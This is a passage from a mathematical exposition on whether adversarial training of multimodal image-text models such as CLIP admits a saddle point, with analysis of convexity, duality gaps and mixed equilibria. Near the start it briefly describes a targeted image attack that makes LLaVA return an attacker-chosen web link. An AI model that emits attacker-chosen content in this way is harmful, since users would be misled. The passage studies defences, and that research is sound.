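The attacker and the trainer sometimes have different objectives even within one training method. Zhou and colleagues attack a text by finding the edit that moves its embedding furthest, but then train the model to lower a contrastive loss, so the text half of their game is not zero-sum. End-to-end training uses one loss for both sides, but that loss is only a stand-in for caption quality, because a correct caption in unexpected words scores badly.

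Real attackers may also want the model to give a particular answer. Schlarmann and colleagues show an altered street photograph for which LLaVA, with the original CLIP encoder, returns a web link the attacker chose. Malik and colleagues write such a targeted attack as minimising the loss on the attacker's sentence. This differs from maximising the loss on the correct answer, because gibberish would achieve only the latter. The trainer's loss still gives some protection. If the correct answer keeps a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, the attacker's sentence must stay below one half, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one.

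## Which parts of the multimodal problem break convexity and concavity?

Sion's theorem would rule out a duality gap in adversarial training if the loss were quasiconvex in the weights and quasiconcave in the attack, and the theorem's other conditions also held. Each of these two properties must hold for every fixed choice of the other player and on every segment between two of a player's own choices. A single segment violates them if the loss rises above its value at both endpoints as the weights vary, or falls below both as the attack varies, and such segments exist even in examples with one or two variables.

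### Weights

A two-layer network with a single weight in each layer multiplies its input by $w_1w_2$. If the target for the input 1 is 1, the squared loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. This loss is 0 at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ but 1 at their midpoint, $(0,0)$. A convex or quasiconvex function is never higher at a midpoint than at both ends, so the loss is neither. If an attacker can choose any input from 0.9 to 1.1, the worst-case loss is 0.01 at both ends and still 1 at the midpoint, so it is not convex or quasiconvex either.

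CLIP contains this product even without hidden layers. If the image encoder multiplies its input by $w_1$ and the text encoder multiplies its input by $w_2$, the similarity of image $x$ and text $t$ is $w_1w_2xt$. *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues, 2023) studies the same model with matrices in place of single weights. The best encoders in that model are never unique, because rotating or reflecting both sets of embeddings in the same way leaves every similarity unchanged.

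Full-size CLIP has this symmetry too, since each encoder ends in a matrix and a shared reflection doesn't change cosine similarity. Flipping the sign of every coordinate of both embeddings except the first therefore leaves the loss unchanged. Averaging the flipped model with the original leaves only the first coordinate, so every similarity is 1 or $-1$ and the captions fall into two groups, with identical scores within each group. With a batch of 32,768 pairs, the contrastive loss of such a model is at least $\ln 16{,}384$, about 9.7, whereas guessing gives 10.4. If the loss were quasiconvex, the averaged model's loss could not exceed the original's, so no CLIP model could have a loss below 9.7. Methods that freeze the text encoder, such as TeCoA, remove this symmetry but keep the ones inside the image encoder.

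*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues weight changes that leave a network's output the same for every input. Examples include reordering the neurons in a hidden layer or the attention heads in a transformer. With ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also preserves the output. Because the output stays the same on attacked inputs too, none of these changes affects the worst-case loss.

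A layer of 10 neurons has $10!$ orderings, about 3.6 million, all with the same loss. Averaging the weights over all of them makes every neuron identical, so the layer can do no more than a single neuron. If the loss were quasiconvex in the weights, the averaged layer would do at least as well as the original, and widening a layer would never lower the best achievable loss. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks need significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images.

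Fine-tuning has the same problem. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie et al., 2025) keeps each of CLIP's weight matrices $W_0$ fixed and trains a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. The pairs $(B,A)$ and $(-B,-A)$ give the same correction, so they have the same loss. Their midpoint is zero, which is the original CLIP. If fine-tuning lowered the adversarial loss, the loss is higher at the midpoint than at either pair, so it is not convex in $(B,A)$.

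Cross-entropy is convex in a network's output scores, so any non-convexity in the weights comes from how the scores depend on them. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021) use this distinction between scores and weights to prove a minimax theorem for some other neural-network games in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*.

### Image perturbations

The attacker's side fails even for a linear classifier. Such a classifier predicts the sign of $w^\top x$, and for a label $y$ of 1 or $-1$ its hinge loss is

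$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w^\top(x+\delta)\big).$$

The hinge loss of a linear classifier, $\max(0, 1 - y\,w^\top(x+\delta))$, is the larger of zero and a linear function of the perturbation $\delta$, so it is convex in $\delta$. The minimax theorem assumes the loss is concave in $\delta$, because the adversary maximises over it. With one pixel, $y = w = x = 1$ and a budget of 1, the loss is $\max(0,-\delta)$, which is 1 at $\delta=-1$ and 0 at $\delta=1$. A concave loss would be at least $1/2$ at the midpoint, $\delta=0$, but this one is 0.

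If the loss is convex in the perturbation, its maximum over the $\ell_\infty$ ball is reached at a corner, where every pixel is changed by the maximum amount. This is because every perturbation in the ball is a weighted average of the corners, and a convex function is never higher at a weighted average than at the worst of the points averaged. For the hinge loss, *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) gives the worst corner as $\delta = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which is the same for every image in a class.

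For a single image, this loss is still quasiconcave, because the perturbations that raise it to at least some positive level $c$ are those with $y\,w^\top\delta$ below a threshold, and these form a convex set. But the attacker chooses perturbations for all the images at once, and the average loss need not be quasiconcave. With two copies of the one-pixel image above, the perturbations $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ each give an average loss of $1/2$, but their midpoint $(0,0)$ gives 0. Balcan and colleagues nevertheless prove that the linear game has a saddle point, given a penalty on large weights and some assumptions about the data.

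In a deep network, the loss can be neither convex nor concave in the perturbation $\delta$. For example, two ReLU neurons can compute $|\delta|$. If that is the score of the right class and the only wrong class scores 0, the cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-|\delta|})$. This loss is 0.69 at $\delta=0$ and 0.31 at $\delta=\pm1$, so it rises above the chord between $-1$ and $1$ and is not convex. At $\delta=1/2$ it is 0.47, which is below the chord from 0 to 1 (0.50 at that point), so it is not concave.

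Real image classifiers also break quasiconcavity for single images. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points around images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They found many local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball of allowed perturbations. Along the segment between two of them, the loss was convex and lower in the middle than at the ends by a constant factor. Under quasiconcavity, the loss between two points can't fall below the lower of the losses at those points.

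FARE's loss is not concave in the perturbation at the start of training. The new encoder then equals the original one, so a clean image has a loss of exactly 0. If the perturbations $\delta$ and $-\delta$ both move the embedding, both have a positive loss, but their midpoint is the clean image. This argument works for any encoder. The gradient at the clean image is also zero, so PGD has to start somewhere else.

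Ghiasvand and colleagues prove that their fine-tuning method approaches a stationary point of the worst-case loss, but they assume that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The linear classifier already violates this assumption. A large enough penalty on the perturbation would restore concavity, but it would also change the problem.

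### Text edits

The allowed text edits do not form a convex set, because no text lies halfway between "a dog" and "a dot". In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) call the space of texts "neither continuous nor convex".

They work instead with word vectors, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. For each word, they let the attacker pick any weighted average of the vectors of its allowed substitutes. These averages form the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the substitutes. The attacker can then follow gradients rather than search a long list of texts.

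However, most points in the hull do not correspond to any word. Suppose two substitutes have the vectors $-1$ and $1$ and the loss is $1-v^2$. Both words give a loss of 0, but the midpoint, which is not a word, gives 1. The hull contains every real substitute, so the worst loss over the hull is an upper bound on the worst loss over real texts. However, training against the hull can waste effort on impossible attacks. Taking the hull also makes the attacker's set convex without changing the loss. If the loss is $v^2$ instead, both words give 1 and the midpoint gives 0, so the loss is still not quasiconcave.

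Dong and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the attacker's weighted average towards a single word. In one of their tests, a model trained without the penalty classified 61.6% of texts correctly under a synonym-substitution attack called PWWS, compared with 78.3% for a model trained with the largest penalty they tried. Under another attack, accuracy rose only from 75.1% to 76.1%, so the benefit depends a good deal on the attack.

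If the attacker may change only one word, the convex hull of the allowed captions still includes a caption with half of a change to the third word and half of another to the seventh. Character edits are harder to handle because a typo can split one token into several. The original and edited captions then have different numbers of vectors, and there is no obvious way to average them.

Giving the attacker more freedom during training can also reduce the model's accuracy on clean inputs. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues adversarially trained only CLIP's text encoder and let the attack create new English words, accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 74.7% to 65.5%.

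### Attacks on images and text together

Suppose the image and the text are single numbers, $a$ and $b$, and each encoder passes its input through unchanged. The similarity is $ab$. An attacker who adds $u$ to the image and $v$ to the text, and wants to break the match, maximises

$$g(u,v) = -(a+u)(b+v).$$

For fixed $v$ this is linear in $u$, and for fixed $u$ it is linear in $v$, so each attack on its own is a concave problem. Both perturbations belong to the same player, though, so the theorem needs quasiconcavity in the pair. The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is

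$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $+1$ and $-1$. A concave function has no positive eigenvalue. Here the loss curves upwards when $u$ and $v$ move in opposite directions and downwards when they move together.

Suppose $a=b=0$ and each modality has a budget of 1. The attacks $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ both give $g=1$, but their midpoint $(0,0)$ gives 0, so $g$ is not even quasiconcave in $(u,v)$. Attacking one modality alone gains nothing, since $g(u,0)=g(0,v)=0$ for every $u$ and $v$. Both partial derivatives of $g$ are zero at $(0,0)$, so PGD that starts from the clean pair never moves.

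This example drops CLIP's softmax. *CovMatch* (2025) justifies a linear contrastive loss as an approximation to the usual one when the temperature $\tau$ is high, but CLIP's temperature ends up low, at about 0.01. But the failure doesn't depend on the temperature. With one wrong caption whose similarity to the image is always 0, the cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-s/\tau})$, where $s=(a+u)(b+v)$. This loss rises whenever $s$ falls, so the same three points break quasiconcavity.

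With linear encoders $W_I$ and $W_T$, the interaction term is $-u^\top M v$, where $M = W_I^\top W_T$. The nonzero eigenvalues of its Hessian are plus and minus the singular values of $M$, which measure how strongly the model links directions in image space to directions in text space. Nakada and colleagues show that minimising the linear loss, with a penalty that keeps $M$ small, makes these singular values proportional to the strongest correlations between images and captions in the data. Learning a stronger link between the two modalities therefore increases the positive curvature that breaks concavity. If a model also matches audio with both images and text, the interaction in one dimension is $-(uv+ur+vr)$, where $r$ perturbs the audio. Its eigenvalues are $-2$, $1$ and $1$, so two directions have positive curvature instead of one.

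The case $a=b=0$ exaggerates how much the attacker needs both modalities. With $a=b=1$ and budgets of 0.1, attacking either modality alone lowers the similarity by 0.1, and attacking both lowers it by 0.19, slightly less than the sum. Actual models are closer to this second case. In the retrieval tests of *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), attacking the images alone disabled CLIP. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (2022) reports that image attacks did more damage than text attacks and that combining them could do more damage than either alone.

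### Why small budgets do not settle it

A smooth loss looks almost linear close up, and a linear function is concave. Near a clean image,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the Hessian with respect to the image. Halving the budget halves the largest possible linear term and quarters the largest possible quadratic one. In the example with $a=b=1$ and budgets of 0.1, the attacks $(-0.1,0)$ and $(0,-0.1)$ both bring the similarity down to 0.9, and their midpoint brings it down to 0.9025. Quasiconcavity still fails, but only by 0.0025.

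For an image, though, a small budget per pixel can add up to a large perturbation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers. If each changes by 4/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 6.1, and the quadratic term can be as large as 18.5 times the largest eigenvalue of $H$. The linear term can also vanish, as it does at $a=b=0$, where the whole gain comes from the interaction however small the budget. Text edits cannot be made arbitrarily small, because the smallest possible edit is one character.

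Evidence is mixed on how close trained networks are to linear. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) compares loss surfaces before and after adversarial training. The original network's loss curved sharply in certain directions, and adversarial training made it much closer to linear. As a result, simple attacks worked almost as well as complex ones on the adversarially trained network.

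*SORA* (2026) describes the opposite outcome in training against a one-step attack of fixed size. Along the attack's direction, accuracy fell sharply at a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. In the reverse direction, it stayed high at 2/255 and fell at 6/255. If the loss were close to linear along that line, a larger step in the harmful direction would do more damage. The network had learned to resist perturbations of the size used in training but remained weak at other sizes. Approximate linearity therefore depends on the weights, whereas the theorem needs concavity for all the weights the trainer might choose. Even a loss exactly linear in the perturbation would meet the theorem's conditions only on the attacker's side, because the loss would still not be quasiconvex in the weights.

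### The conditions that hold

The attacker's set, which consists of all pairs of an allowed perturbation and an allowed text, is compact because the image ball is closed and bounded and the list of texts is finite. The set of plans that choose one such pair for each of finitely many examples is also compact.

The loss is usually continuous as well, because networks combine continuous operations and any function on a finite list of texts is continuous. Two exceptions are cosine similarity, which is undefined when an embedding is zero, and accuracy, which jumps when the predicted label changes. With a continuous loss and a compact set of attacks, every model has a worst attack, and the worst-case loss $\varphi(\theta)$ changes continuously with the weights.

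The weights form a convex set but not a compact one, since they can grow without limit. Gidel and colleagues regard this as the easier of the two obstacles in neural-network games, because a trainer can bound the weights. Without a bound, there may be no best weights and so no saddle point. Consider a classifier with one weight $w$, the input 1 and a perturbation budget of $1/2$. Its worst-case cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-w/2})$, which is 0.007 at $w=10$ and falls towards 0 as $w$ grows but never reaches it. If the trainer caps $w$ at 10, the best weight is 10.

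Similarly, Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, show that some functions have no best approximation among networks of a fixed size. The weights grow without limit as the approximation improves. Bounding the weights ensures that a best approximation exists.

| Condition | Status in multimodal training | Consequence |
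|---|---|---|
| Weights form a convex set | Holds | Any average of two networks' weights is an allowed choice |
| Loss is quasiconvex in the weights | Fails, because of interchangeable neurons and products of weights | The average of two good networks can be useless |
| Image perturbations form a convex set | Holds for the usual $\ell_\infty$ ball | PGD can return to the set after each step |
| Loss is quasiconcave in the image perturbations | Fails; with a linear classifier and hinge loss it holds for one image but not for two | Strong attacks can lie far apart, with weaker ones between them |
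| Text edits form a convex set | Fails; the convex hull contains points that are no text | Training on the hull lowers only an upper bound on the worst-case loss |
| Loss is quasiconcave in image and text perturbations jointly | Fails even if it is linear in each | Attacking one modality at a time can miss the worst attack |
| Attacks form a compact set | Holds | With a continuous loss, every model has a worst attack |
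| Weights form a compact set | Fails unless the trainer bounds them | Best weights may not exist |
| Loss is continuous | Holds, except where an embedding is zero | The worst-case loss varies continuously with the weights |

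## Is there a saddle point between one network and one attack?

A game can have a saddle point without meeting the conditions of the minimax theorem, so multimodal adversarial training may still have one even though it fails those conditions. Mądry and colleagues use the phrase "saddle point problem" for the min-max form, without claiming that an equilibrium exists.

### Two models and two attacks

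Suppose a team has two finished models and must release one of them. The attacker can alter either the image or the text, and has to use the same kind of attack on every example. The average losses are:

| | Image attack | Text attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lower of the two | 0.3 | 0.2 | |

If the team moves first, it should release model B and expect a loss of 0.8. If the attacker moves first, it should choose the image attack, and the team responds with model B for a loss of 0.3. The min-max value is 0.8, the max-min value is 0.3, and the duality gap is 0.5.

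No cell of the table is a saddle point. With model A and the image attack, the team would rather switch to B. Against B the attacker would rather edit the text, against text edits the team would rather have A, and against A the attacker goes back to the image. Model B is still the right one to release, since its worst case is the milder. (A team that picked between the models at random could get below 0.8, as the next section works out.)

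The gap depends on the particular losses in this example. If model B's loss under the text attack were only 0.25, model B and the image attack would form a saddle point with a loss of 0.3. The gap arises when making a model more robust to attacks on one modality makes it less robust to attacks on the other.

### An attacker who pays for each perturbation

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) that a family of games has no pure equilibrium. In these games, the defender picks a classifier for two classes, and the attacker moves each example by at most a fixed distance. The loss counts errors instead of using cross-entropy, and examples of both classes can occur anywhere in the input space.

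Such a game can have a saddle point even without further conditions. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 1 for one class and $-1$ for the other, and the classes are equally common. The best classifier puts its threshold at 0 and misclassifies 16% of clean examples. An attacker who can move each example by at most 0.5 shifts them all by 0.5 towards the other class, which raises the error to 31%. The class means are now 0.5 and $-0.5$, so the best threshold is still 0. No allowed attack raises the error further at that threshold, so neither player can do better by changing strategy.

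Pinot and colleagues call this kind of equilibrium "pathological (and trivial)" because the attacker wastes most of its effort shifting examples that the classifier already gets wrong or that lie too far from the cut to flip. They therefore subtract a penalty from the attacker's payoff, equal to a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 multiplied by either the share of examples moved or the average distance moved.

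Now the attacker moves only the examples it can push across the boundary at 0. In the example above, it moves upper-class examples between 0 and 0.5 to below 0, and lower-class examples between $-0.5$ and 0 to above 0. The error is still 31%. But the strip from 0 to 0.5 now contains only lower-class examples, and the strip from $-0.5$ to 0 only upper-class ones, so a classifier that swaps its labels in the two strips errs on 7% of the attacked examples, fewer than on clean data. A new attack on this classifier, however, raises its error to 50%.

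The general proof follows the same lines. Flipping a correctly classified example earns the attacker 1 and costs less than 1, so the attacker empties the strip beside the boundary of every example that the classifier labels correctly there. Examples of the other class remain in it. The classifier would do better on the attacked data by relabelling the strip, so it was not a best reply. Hence no pure equilibrium exists for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. (The argument needs a boundary. If one class is so common that the best classifier always gives that label, no attack can change anything, and doing nothing is an equilibrium.)

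In the example, the saddle point exists with no perturbation penalty ($\lambda = 0$) but disappears at $\lambda = 0.001$, although the attacker does the same damage in both cases. Without a penalty, the attacker does equally well wherever it puts the hopeless examples, so it can put them where they keep the classifier's cut optimal. Standard adversarial training doesn't penalize perturbations, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

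Although the saddle point in the example disappears abruptly, the advantage of moving second grows only gradually with $\lambda$. The penalty changes the payoff by at most $\lambda$, so neither the min-max nor the max-min value can move by more than that. The two values agree at $\lambda = 0$, so at $\lambda = 0.01$ the duality gap is at most one percentage point of error.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that the min-max value always strictly exceeds the max-min value, so an attack designed to work on every classifier is never as good as one tailored to a known classifier. The absence of a saddle point doesn't by itself imply this, because the two values can be equal while one player lacks a best first move. Pinot and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training "will never achieve a perfect defense", but their theorem rules out only a classifier that remains optimal against the attack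 that is optimal against it. A classifier with the lowest possible worst-case error may still exist.

### Free classifiers and restricted ones

Without the penalty, two-class games have pure equilibria if the classifier may divide the input space into two regions in any way. Pydi and Jog (2022) proved this in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* for any two data distributions, subject to technical conditions, and they attribute the contrast with Pinot and colleagues' result to the penalty. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) removes one of their technical conditions on the data and cites a similar theorem for surrogate losses, which trainers minimise in place of the error count.

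The proof uses the theory of optimal transport, but for finitely many examples a theorem about graphs is enough. The graph links two examples of opposite classes if the attacker can turn both into the same input. The classifier must give that input a single label, so it can protect at most one of the two. The examples it leaves unprotected must include at least one from every link, and it can protect all the others. An attacker who moves first can choose links that have no example in common and turn the two examples in each link into the same input, which forces one error per link. By Kőnig's theorem, the smallest set of examples that touches every link is exactly as large as the largest set of links with no example in common. With best play, the number of errors is therefore the same whoever moves first, and both players have a best first move. The argument doesn't depend on the kind of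 attack, so it covers pixel changes, text edits and combinations of them.

Kőnig's theorem needs the links to run between two groups, and Pydi and Jog say it is unclear how far their equilibrium result extends beyond two classes. Models that match images with captions choose among many more than two answers, and the equilibrium can fail even with one-word captions. Suppose a model has to match "pin", "pot" and "pea" to three pictures, and the attacker may change one character. The typo "pon" is one character from both "pin" and "pot", "poa" is one from "pot" and "pea", and "pia" is one from "pea" and "pin". The model can classify only one of the three words correctly under every possible change, so its worst-case error is at least 2/3. An attacker who moves first and picks one change per word can turn "pin" and "pot" into "pon" and force one error. No text is within one character of all three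 words, so the attacker can't force more, and the max-min value is 1/3.

Restricting the classifier can also remove the equilibrium. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) gives an example with two classes and no penalty. Half the inputs have the label $-1$ and sit at 0. The other half have the label 1 and are split equally between $-1$ and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1, and the defender has only two classifiers, one that answers 1 for inputs below $-1/2$ and one that answers 1 for inputs above $1/2$.

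Under attack, each classifier gets every example wrong, so the min-max value is 1. But if the attacker moves first and sends all the examples at 0 the same way, left or right, the defender can pick the classifier that still labels them correctly, which lowers the error to 1/2. Even if the attacker sends half of them each way, the error is only 3/4.

The gap disappears if the defender may use any classifier. A classifier that always answers $-1$ errs on half the examples whatever the attacker does, and the attacker can guarantee an error of 1/2 by moving every example to 0, where the classes look identical. A neural network gives the defender more choice than two fixed classifiers but less than the set of all classifiers, so neither result settles whether a saddle point exists for neural networks.

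### A linear classifier with an equilibrium

Balcan and colleagues found that one restricted family, the linear classifier with hinge loss from the previous section, has a pure equilibrium even though Sion's theorem doesn't apply to it. The trainer adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ to the loss, where $w$ is the weight vector and $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The attacker can change each feature of each example by up to $\varepsilon$.

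They assume that feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ when the label is 1 and $-\mu_i$ when it is $-1$, and that the features are independent given the label. The features can otherwise have any distributions. A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$, meaning the attacker can shift its mean to zero or past it, which removes or reverses what the feature indicates about the label. The other features are robust.

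To prove that an equilibrium exists, Balcan and colleagues construct one. With the signs chosen so that every mean is positive for the label 1, the steps are:

1. The attacker shifts every robust feature by the full budget against the label. Each keeps a positive mean of $\mu_i - \varepsilon$.
2. The attacker shifts every non-robust feature by exactly $\mu_j$ against the label, so that its mean becomes zero in both classes.
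3. The trainer's best reply puts zero weight on the non-robust features. They now add only noise, which cannot lower a convex loss on average, and any weight on them costs something through the penalty. The weights on the robust features are zero or positive.
4. Against these weights, the attack is already optimal. It uses the full budget on the robust features, and on the others no perturbation makes any difference, because their weight is zero.

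Neither player can gain by changing, so the pair is a saddle point. The classifier is the same in every equilibrium. If two equilibria had different weights, both weight vectors would be best replies to the same attack, because the classifier from one saddle point and the attack from another also form a saddle point. But the penalty on large weights makes the loss strictly convex in $w$, so each attack has only one best reply. So in every equilibrium, the classifier ignores all the features that the attacker can reverse.

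The attack in step 2 changes features that the classifier ignores, and Pinot and colleagues penalise this kind of needless perturbation. The game can still have an equilibrium with such a penalty. Suppose there is one feature, equal to 0.1 times the label, with a budget of 0.3 and $\lambda = 1$. Without a penalty on the attacker, the equilibrium has a shift of 0.1 and a weight of 0. With a penalty of 0.01 per unit of shift, the equilibrium moves to a shift of 0.09 and a weight of 0.01. At that weight, each unit of shift raises the loss by as much as the penalty, so the attacker has no reason to change the shift. The remaining mean of 0.01 makes 0.01 the trainer's best weight. The non-existence result therefore depends on using a loss that counts errors, as well as on the penalty. Under that loss, an attack either changes an example's classification or achieves nothing, so the attacker cannot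 be indifferent in this way.

### Why training can miss it

Balcan and colleagues then ask whether adversarial training reaches the equilibrium. They model it as alternating best replies, in which the attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current weights and the trainer then finds the best weights for the perturbed data. In the one-feature example, the trainer's best weight equals the feature's mean after the attack. The rounds below start from a weight trained on clean data.

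| Round | Current weight | Attacker's shift | Mean after the attack | New weight | Worst-case loss of the new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | $-0.3$ | $-0.2$ | $-0.2$ | 1.10 |
| 2 | $-0.2$ | $+0.3$ | $0.4$ | $0.4$ | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.4 | $-0.3$ | $-0.2$ | $-0.2$ | 1.10 |

The weight's sign keeps flipping. At the equilibrium weight of 0, the worst-case loss is 1, lower than in any round. Starting at the equilibrium doesn't prevent the cycle. When the weight is 0, the usual formula for the worst perturbation, $-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, gives no shift, so the trainer sees the clean mean of 0.1, chooses a weight of 0.1, and the cycle begins. The equilibrium requires a shift of 0.1, which is one of many optimal attacks on a weight of 0, and nothing in the procedure selects it.

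Balcan and colleagues prove that the sign reversal is general. If a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next is zero or negative, and vice versa. The weights could still converge if these swings shrank to zero. To rule that out, they consider data with one feature that agrees with the label with a fixed probability and many weak non-robust features, each with a mean below half the budget. With enough weak features and a large enough $\lambda$, the classifier keeps a substantial part of its weight on the weak features in every round, so it never converges.

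They tested this on synthetic data with one feature that was right 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak ones with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01. The attack budget was 0.02. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack, because the weak features together identify the label almost perfectly but the attacker can reverse all of them.

A linear classifier allows a better method. Because the worst perturbation has a formula, the trainer can substitute it into the loss and minimise

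$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1 - y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

directly. This is the worst-case loss, and it is convex in $w$, because the maximum of convex functions is convex. On the synthetic data it led to a classifier with 70% accuracy both on clean data and under attack, which is what the one robust feature allows.

The same contrast appeared in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with an attack budget of 64/255 and five gradient steps on the weights per round. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 80% with direct minimisation and about 20% with alternating training. With one gradient step per round, the two methods did about equally well, but alternating training became much worse at two or three steps, as the trainer came closer to a full best reply. Ordinary adversarial training takes one weight step per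 batch of fresh attacks, so the experiment is more a reason to avoid fitting the network too closely to one round's attacks than a reason to expect standard training to fail.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, states, "Equilibrium existence is not the same as training convergence." For example, the linear game has a robust equilibrium with unique weights, but a natural training procedure fails to reach it. A later section covers further problems with gradient steps, including cycles in convex-concave games.

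### Deep multimodal networks

Balcan and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, and most of their argument relies on linearity. A deep network has no formula for the worst perturbation, and its worst-case loss is not convex in the weights. Their uniqueness result also cannot carry over as stated. If a network is in equilibrium with an attack, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer gives different weights with the same outputs, and so another equilibrium. At best, the function the network computes could be unique.

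In the linear model, the attacker can shift each feature separately, so a single attack can cancel every non-robust feature while shifting every robust one as far as allowed. In a deep network, changing a pixel moves many learned features together, so there may be no allowed perturbation that cancels all the reversible features at once.

The proof holds for some simple multimodal models, such as a classifier that adds a linear score for the image features to a linear score for the text features, if the attacker can shift the text features continuously. Because the proof treats each feature separately, the equilibrium exists even when images and text have different budgets, as long as the independence assumption holds. CLIP is different because its similarity score multiplies image features by text features. The weight on each image feature is a coordinate of the text embedding, which an attacker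 can alter by editing the text, so the trainer cannot fix that weight at zero.

Zhang and colleagues say that with neural networks a saddle point "may not always exist", while Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, make the stronger claim that Nash equilibria do not exist for networks with a fixed structure. That is too strong as a general statement, since the linear classifier is a network without hidden layers and has a Nash equilibrium. Their main result is a proof that a best network exists when the trainer moves first and the attacker replies, and that this is the network adversarial training looks for. If the loss is the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the right class, this network also has the highest accuracy under attack of any network with the same structure. A trainer can therefore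 have a best network to aim for whether or not a saddle point exists.

Proofs of equilibrium for larger models tend to change the game by allowing randomised strategies. *DUEL* (2026), for example, trains two multimodal policies, a challenger and a solver, against each other and proves that their game has a Nash equilibrium. The proof uses Glicksberg's theorem, so the equilibrium is in mixed strategies and need not consist of a single challenger and a single solver.

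For a given trained network and attack, it is much easier to refute a saddle point than to confirm one. A stronger attack refutes it, and so does another network with a lower loss on the same attacked examples. Researchers can search for both with ordinary attacks and training. Confirming a saddle point requires proving that no allowed perturbation raises the loss and that no choice of weights lowers it on the fixed attacked data. Both are global claims about non-convex problems, so a failed search for a better attack or better weights proves neither.

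## Do mixed strategies restore the minimax guarantee?

Letting the trainer and the attacker both randomise closes the duality gap in adversarial training, under conditions that multimodal models usually meet. This requires the trainer to answer queries with a network drawn from a distribution, and the attacker must not see the draw.

### Mixing two models

In the previous section's table, model A has a loss of 0.9 under the image attack and 0.2 under the text attack, while model B has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. A team that releases a single model should release B, whose worst-case loss is 0.8.

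Suppose instead that the team uses model A for each query with probability $p$ and model B otherwise. The expected loss is $0.3+0.6p$ under the image attack and $0.8-0.6p$ under the text attack. The worst-case expected loss is smallest when the two are equal, at $p=5/12$, where both are 0.55.

An attacker who moves first can guarantee the same expected loss. If the attacker changes the image with probability $q$ and the text otherwise, the expected loss is $0.2+0.7q$ for model A and $0.8-0.5q$ for model B. Both equal 0.55 at $q=1/2$. The two mixtures form a saddle point, so the gap of 0.5 between the pure-strategy values disappears.

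### An equilibrium for every finite dataset

Mixed strategies also restore the minimax guarantee for real networks and real attacks, under the conditions below. This follows from Glicksberg's theorem and is not taken from the literature on multimodal models. The theorem requires compact sets of pure strategies and a continuous payoff. As an earlier section showed, the attacker's plans for finitely many image-text examples form a compact set, and the loss is continuous as long as no embedding is zero. If the trainer also caps the size of every weight, the allowed weights form a compact set too.

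So a saddle point exists, made up of a distribution over networks and a distribution over attack plans. The derivation uses no convexity or concavity. It still holds when images and text share a budget, or when there is a third modality such as audio. It also holds for the contrastive loss if the attacker's plan lists perturbations for each of the finitely many possible batches.

When the loss is an average over examples, the attacker's mixed strategy is fairly simple, consisting of a separate distribution over attacks for each example. The trainer's mixed strategy can be much more complicated, because it may be a distribution over a great many networks.

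A standard sampling argument gives an upper limit on how many networks the defender needs. Suppose the loss counts errors and the attacker has $M$ possible attacks on each example. If the defender draws $k$ networks at random from the optimal distribution and uses each with equal probability, the resulting mixture has, on average, a worst-case error at most $\sqrt{\ln M/(2k)}$ above the value of the game, however many examples there are. With 1,000 attacks per example, about 1,400 networks are enough to come within five percentage points. But if the attacker can move each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image by up to four grey levels either way, $M$ is $9^{150{,}528}$ and the same formula gives 66 million networks, though a particular game may need far fewer.

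### Mixtures of trained networks

Meunier and colleagues proved a more general theorem, which covers any data distribution and puts no cap on the weights. They describe the attacker's choice as a new data distribution $Q$, which the attacker makes from the original distribution by moving each input at most $\varepsilon$ and leaving its label alone. If $\mu$ is the trainer's distribution over networks, then

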